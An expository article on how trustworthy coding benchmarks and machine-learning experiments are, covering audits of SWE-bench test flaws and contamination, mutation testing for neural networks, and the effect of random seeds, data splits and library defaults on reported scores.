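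OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

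The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Selecting problems this way also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, since a model would pass those tests.

OpenAI also identified 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description but that GPT-5.2 had solved. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem texts, which they had evidently seen in training. A model that passes an unfair test because it has memorized the answer is much like a classifier that has learned to repeat a wrong label.

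OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human supervision judged 200 of its 731 public problems to be broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. This time the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of the problems are broken, models must be passing some of the broken ones.

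Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have a published audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. This would not prevent errors, but readers could see how many the organisers had looked for.

### How mutation testing works

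These audits relied on people rereading labels or tests, which takes a lot of work. Mutation testing is a more automatic way to evaluate a set of tests, but it measures whether the tests would detect a fault, not whether their expected answers are right. The tester inserts small faults into copies of a program. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" a mutant if they all pass on the original program but at least one fails on the mutant.

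Suppose a program decides whether someone is an adult with the rule "age ≥ 18", and has two tests: a person of 10 is not an adult, and a person of 30 is. A tool might produce four mutants:

- "age < 18" gets both tests wrong, so the tests kill it.
- "age = 18" gives the wrong answer for the person of 30, so they kill it too.
- "age > 18" passes both tests and survives.
- "age > 17" behaves exactly like the original for whole numbers, so no test could kill it.

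The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that aren't equivalent to the original, here 2/3. The tester can see from the surviving mutant that the test set lacks a test for a person of exactly 18. Adding that test kills the mutant and raises the score to 3/3.

Real faults are usually more complex than a changed symbol, so mutation testing depends on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is close to correct, so small changes resemble their real mistakes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Studies of ordinary software have found that mutants are reasonable stand-ins for real faults.

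### Which part of a machine learning system is the program?

In 2018, two research groups proposed mutation testing for neural networks, with tools called MuNN and DeepMutation. Both change the weights or neurons of a trained model. DeepMutation can also change the training data or code and train a new model. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021), Panichella and Liem argue that some of these changes do not count as mutation testing.

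They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes. The training data are the tests, since each image comes with an expected answer. The training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained model is the program. The algorithm keeps adjusting the model until enough of the tests pass, say 90%. The developer then goes through a similar cycle with the held-out test data, and replaces the model if it gets too many of the answers wrong.

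On this view, changing a training image's label from "cat" to "dog" changes a test's expected answer, while changing a weight in the trained model changes the program. Mutation testing is supposed to alter the program but not the tests, so only changes to a trained model clearly qualify. Panichella and Liem regard changes to the training data as extending the tests. They find changes to the training code ambiguous, because that code could be the program or only a specification for it.

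The comparison is helpful, but one can draw the line between program and tests elsewhere. A tester who wants to judge the held-out test data can treat the training data as source code, which training turns into a program much as a compiler would. Changing a training label then changes the program but not the held-out tests. This reading fits rather well with Liem and Panichella's own 2020 argument that labels help produce the program. Their request that researchers state what they count as program and what as tests is sensible on either view.

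### Competent programmers and small faults

Panichella and Liem also doubt that the two hypotheses apply to machine learning. The "programmer" that sets the weights is an algorithm following a strict procedure. Some mutation tools duplicate a layer, which is a mistake the algorithm would never make. People do make mistakes when they collect data, but the important ones are often not small. A dataset can be biased even if every example in it is correct, and a tool that alters a few examples won't reproduce that bias.

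It is also unclear what "close to correct" means for a model. A perfect fit to the training data is a bad sign because it suggests the model has memorised them. Even a perfect score on the test data doesn't prove that the model is correct, since the labels may be wrong.

The coupling effect depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults, and there is no obvious one in neural networks. Changing one neuron may have a large effect or almost none, depending on where it is. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce very different weights, even without an inserted fault. So when a mutant's output differs from the original's, a tester can't tell whether the fault or chance is responsible.

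### Telling a mutant from a retrained model

Researchers had begun working on this last difficulty before the critique appeared. In 2020 Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed training several copies of the original and the mutant and comparing the two groups statistically. DeepCrime, a tool that Tonella and others released in 2021, trains 20 copies of each. It counts a mutant as killed if the difference in accuracy between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least half a standard deviation.

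Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the verdict still depends on which 20 copies one happens to train. They trained 200 copies of a model that reads handwritten digits, and 200 more for each of five mutants made by deleting part of the training data. They then applied DeepCrime's test to many random samples of 20. It declared the mutant killed in these shares of the comparisons:

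| Training data deleted | Declared killed |
|---|---|
| None (no mutation) | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% false alarm rate is close to the 5% expected with a threshold of 0.05. The middle rows are more worrying, because two teams testing the same mutant could easily reach opposite verdicts.

Tambon and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. They repeat the comparison N times on random samples and count the number of times, k, that the test classifies the mutant as killed. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, the result is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) distribution, which narrows as N grows. With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, its mean is 46/102, or about 0.45. They average such distributions over resampled groups of models and check whether the result is closer to that of a mutant the tests always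 kill or one they never kill. This shows how uncertain the verdict is, but it requires training up to 200 copies of each model. It doesn't address whether the mutants resemble real faults.

### How realistic the mutants are

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, studied that question using 86 real faults from four public collections, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. For each fault they had a faulty and a repaired version, and they made mutants from the repaired one. They used DeepCrime to make changes before training and another tool, DeepMutation++, to change trained models, under two settings. They trained every model five times.

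For each test input t, they calculated a killing probability K(t), the share of the five runs in which the repaired model gave the labelled answer and the mutant did not. They did the same for the real fault, and compared the two in two ways:

coupling = Σ min(K_mutant, K_fault) / Σ K_mutant

similarity = Σ min(K_mutant, K_fault) / Σ max(K_mutant, K_fault)

Suppose a mutant has killing probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 on three inputs, and the real fault has 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The smaller value for each input, summed over the three, gives 1.0. Coupling divides this by the mutant's total, giving 1.0/1.4, or 0.71. Similarity divides it by the sum of the larger values, giving 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. Coupling is high when inputs that expose the mutant also expose the fault. Similarity also falls when an input exposes the fault but not the mutant, as the third does here.

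Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, and the highest median similarity for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favor of these mutants, which may inflate the counts, but the medians also differed significantly in a statistical test (p < 0.001). These mutants take longer to make because each one requires training a new model. Earlier studies found that changing a trained model was roughly 60 to 150 times faster.

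This result supports Panichella and Liem's doubt that altered weights resemble real mistakes. But the changes they were least willing to call mutation testing, those to the training data and code, produce more realistic faults. Even these faults are not very realistic. Typical similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25 for each kind of change made before training, and both measures were lower for faults in data than for faults in programs. The study covers only faults that the researchers could reproduce, in classifiers built with one family of software.

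A high mutation score would not show that the labels are right, either. Ahmed and colleagues count an input as exposing a mutant when the repaired model gives the labelled answer and the mutant gives a different one. If the label is wrong and the repaired model matches it, a mutant that names the object correctly counts as a caught fault.

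## How random choices and software defaults change results

Training runs differ by chance, which complicates mutation testing and also affects ordinary test scores. If a new method scores 0.80 and an old one 0.78, the new method may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. In *Run, Forest, Run?*, Liem and Panichella (2020) measured how much chance and software settings affect results when researchers apply machine learning to software engineering.

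They chose three tasks. Defect prediction estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain faults, so testers can check those parts first. Predictive mutation testing estimates whether a set of tests would kill a mutant, without running the tests on it. Code smell detection looks for badly designed code, such as an overlong method, that may work but is hard to maintain.

Researchers already had reasons to doubt results in this area. Mahmood, Bowes and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility and Replicability of Software Defect Prediction Studies*, found that outside teams had replicated only 13 of 208 defect prediction studies, and that 11 of 29 compared results differed from the original.

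### What researchers left out

Many datasets for these tasks have only a few hundred examples, so the score on a single held-back test set would depend heavily on which examples were in it. Researchers therefore often use 10-fold cross-validation. They randomly divide the data into ten parts of nearly equal size, called folds, train a model on nine of them and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, then average the ten scores. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but the folds are still chosen randomly, and a different division gives a different average.

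Some training algorithms also make random choices. A decision tree classifies an example by checking a series of conditions, such as whether a method has more than 50 lines. A random forest trains many such trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their predictions. The random seed is a number that determines these choices, so running the same software with the same seed should produce the same forest.

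The result can also depend on the software library, since two libraries may use the same name for methods that differ in detail. Liem and Panichella reviewed 45 papers to see how researchers had dealt with these three threats. Researchers repeated the random split in only 22 papers and tried several random seeds in only four. In 29 papers they did not report their parameter values, such as the number of trees, and in six they did not even name the library. No paper dealt adequately with all three threats.

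The figure of 22 is a little harsh because the review's table marks repetition as "not applicable" for at least five of the other 23 papers. Two of these used leave-one-out validation, which tests on each example once by itself, so there was no random split to repeat.

### A hundred runs of each classifier

Liem and Panichella ran eight common classifiers on 26 public datasets, which ranged from 115 to 32,930 examples. They used three implementations of each classifier, from Weka (a Java library), scikit-learn (a Python library), and a collection of packages for the statistical language R. They kept the default settings wherever they could and did very little to prepare the data.

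Liem and Panichella repeated 10-fold cross-validation with 100 different random splits, using the same splits in every library. This required training up to 624,000 models (26 × 8 × 3 × 100 × 10). They then kept one split fixed and tried 100 seeds on the three classifiers that accept a seed in both Weka and scikit-learn: random forests, decision trees and support vector machines.

One of their measures was AUC (area under the curve). In defect prediction, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defective example a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For each classifier and dataset, they recorded the median and the range (the best score minus the worst) over the 100 runs.

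In some defect prediction cases, changing only the split made the AUC vary by more than 0.4, so the same classifier could look almost useless in one run and excellent in another. Changing the seed had a smaller but not negligible effect, and results varied less on larger datasets, as expected. The effect of the seed also depended on the library. Decision trees came out nearly the same for every seed in Weka and R, but not in scikit-learn.

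Whether a classifier ran at all depended on the library. In R, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis gave no results for any of the code smell datasets. Scikit-learn ran both but warned, for the quadratic one, that some of the measurements were redundant. Weka ran both without a warning, so a researcher who used only Weka would have had no sign of a problem.

Liem and Panichella also asked whether any classifier was the best overall. For each task, they ranked all 24 combinations of classifier and library by median AUC on each dataset, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Random forests ranked high in all three libraries, but they were not significantly better than every other classifier.

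Random forests may still have an advantage, because the test is weak with so few datasets. With 24 combinations and the 11 defect prediction datasets, the usual formula requires two average ranks to be about 11 places apart for a significant difference. A classifier could be consistently better than its rivals without reaching that threshold.

### Eleven defective classes

The widest ranges came from data on jEdit, a text editor written in Java. The dataset covers 492 classes (units of Java code), of which only 11 are defective. Liem and Panichella suggest that some folds may have contained no defective class.

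In fact this was almost certain to happen. For all ten folds to receive a defective class, one fold must get two of the 11 and the other nine must get one each. If each defective class is equally likely to land in any fold, there are 10¹¹ possible arrangements. There are 55 ways to choose the two that share a fold, and then 10! ways to assign the pair and the nine single classes to folds, so the probability is

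55 × 10! / 10¹¹ ≈ 0.002

About 99.8% of purely random splits therefore leave at least one fold without a defective class. Requiring the folds to be nearly equal in size barely changes this figure.

AUC is undefined for a fold with no defective classes, because there is nothing to compare with the sound ones. Liem and Panichella used each library's own scoring functions, which may handle this case differently. A fold with only one defective class is also a problem, because its AUC depends entirely on how that class ranks against the 48 or so others.

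Stratified splitting, which spreads each label as evenly as possible over the folds, would have put at least one defective class in every fold. Part of the extreme range may therefore come from the experiment's design rather than the classifiers. Even with stratification, jEdit would not be a good test, because 11 defective classes are too few to measure a classifier precisely.

The range also makes the variation look large, because it tends to grow with the number of runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 runs and 5.0 for 100. A range of 0.4 over 100 runs then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08, and two runs would typically differ by about 0.09. That is much less than 0.4, but still several times the gap between 0.78 and 0.80.

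### Same name, different settings

The three libraries often gave different results for what was supposed to be the same classifier. Liem and Panichella list the default settings, which explain much of this:

| Setting | Weka | scikit-learn | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours: number consulted (k) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Support vector machine: kernel | Polynomial | Radial | Radial |
| Decision tree: algorithm | C4.5 | CART | CART |
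| Random forest: number of trees | 100 | 100 | 500 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an example based on the k most similar examples in the training data. When k is 1, the score depends on a single neighbour, so it can do little more than sort the examples into two groups. When k is 5, the score is the share of the five neighbours that are defective, giving six possible levels and a finer ranking. AUC measures the ranking, so it depends directly on k. The kernel of a support vector machine is the formula for comparing two examples, and it determines the possible shapes of the boundary between labels.

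Weka and R rescale the measurements by default for nearest neighbours and support vector machines, but scikit-learn does not. Without rescaling, a difference of 300 in the number of lines far outweighs a difference of 3 in the number of parameters. This may be why scikit-learn's versions of these two classifiers did worse on several code smell datasets.

The experiment arguably compares settings more than implementations. Anyone who knows that the default k differs can set it to 5 in all three libraries, and the experiment doesn't show how much disagreement would remain. Liem and Panichella say they deliberately imitated a researcher who uses the software as it comes, and 11 of the 45 papers they reviewed mentioned default parameters. That is a good reason to compare defaults when studying whether readers can trust or repeat published results, but it doesn't show that any of the libraries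 contains a fault.

Later work suggests that matching the settings would not remove all the differences. Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, tried to find identical configurations for classifiers in scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret, an R package. They often could not, because the libraries offer different options. Where they did find a match, the scores and predicted labels still differed too often to tell which differences might come from bugs. Only a lenient check, which tested whether the predicted labels differed significantly overall, avoided very many failed tests.

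### Five guidelines

Liem and Panichella end with five guidelines for researchers:

1. Rerun models on many different resamplings of the same dataset.
2. Rerun them with several random seeds, and control the seeds explicitly.
3. Remember that methods with no obvious randomness can still converge to different results, depending on how the software searches for a solution and when it stops.
4. Report parameter values, the names of libraries and functions, and library versions.
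5. Consider which differences are statistically significant.

Software versions matter because defaults change. In version 0.22, scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100, so "a random forest with default settings" can mean two rather different models, depending on the version. Researchers who used AcousticBrainz faced a similar problem with builds of its analysis software. Liem and Panichella found that 100 runs took little computation on datasets of this size, and they want researchers who do fewer to explain why.

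### Whether practice has improved

Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction*, examined papers published from 2019 to 2023. From an estimated 1,585 relevant papers in the Scopus database, they drew a random sample of 20 per year, and added one that they had used for training. At least two reviewers read each of the 101 papers, checked for nine kinds of problem and answered 27 yes-or-no questions about whether another team could reproduce the work.

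The reviewers found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The median reproducibility score was 0.52, or about 14 of the 27 questions. Two-thirds of the papers identified their data clearly, but only 19 linked to their code. Variation in results was relevant to 83 papers, and 32 of them reported it. Among the papers that gave a number of repetitions, the most common number was one, and only six papers used 100. Apparently, 24 papers did not test their models on unseen data, and the reviewers could not tell whether seven others did.

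The total of 427 somewhat overstates the scientific problems because it includes 50 papers that were behind a paywall, which doesn't affect whether their results are right. The audit is also a poor test of whether the guidelines had any effect, since they appeared in December 2020, after many of the audited papers. Destefanis and colleagues also sampled a much wider range of journals and conferences than the 2020 review did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the audit, they saw no improvement from year to year.

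### Variation between runs of language models

Developers of large language models rarely report repeated training runs either. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Four mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onward did. Language models classified the reports and a script checked their quotations, but no person has checked the results. Cost is an obvious reason for the omission, since each extra run can require another full training budget. Türkoğlu therefore asks developers to at least say when a result comes from a single run.

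Testing a finished model repeatedly takes much less computing, and its answers also vary because it normally picks each word partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two programs that let a model run commands and edit files, tried each pair at two levels of randomness, and ran every setup ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

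Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the hardware and software can still change which word the model chooses. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model wrote the same text up to the 94th token (a word or piece of a word), then continued with "search" in one run and "check" in the other. In the first run, it then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

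Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. Their figures match a standard formula for the number of runs per system,

n ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference in scores. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05. With their median s of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. More runs do not correct a faulty benchmark, though, because a test that wrongly rejects a solution will reject it every time.

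Repetition also says little about how a model would do on other problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. They split the variance of a model's score over N problems and R runs into two parts:

variance = (B + W/R) / N

B reflects how much a model's chance of success varies between problems, and W reflects how much its result on the same problem varies between runs. More runs shrink only the W term. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so W was small. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. The choice of problems mattered more than random variation in the answers, much as the choice of split mattered more than the seed in 2020.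 After allowing for both, Zhou and colleagues could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, chance in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. This finding and the seemingly opposite one above can both be true, because models tend to struggle with the same questions, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Repeated runs can therefore help a developer decide which of two models is better, but estimating how well either will do on new problems mostly requires testing it on more problems.
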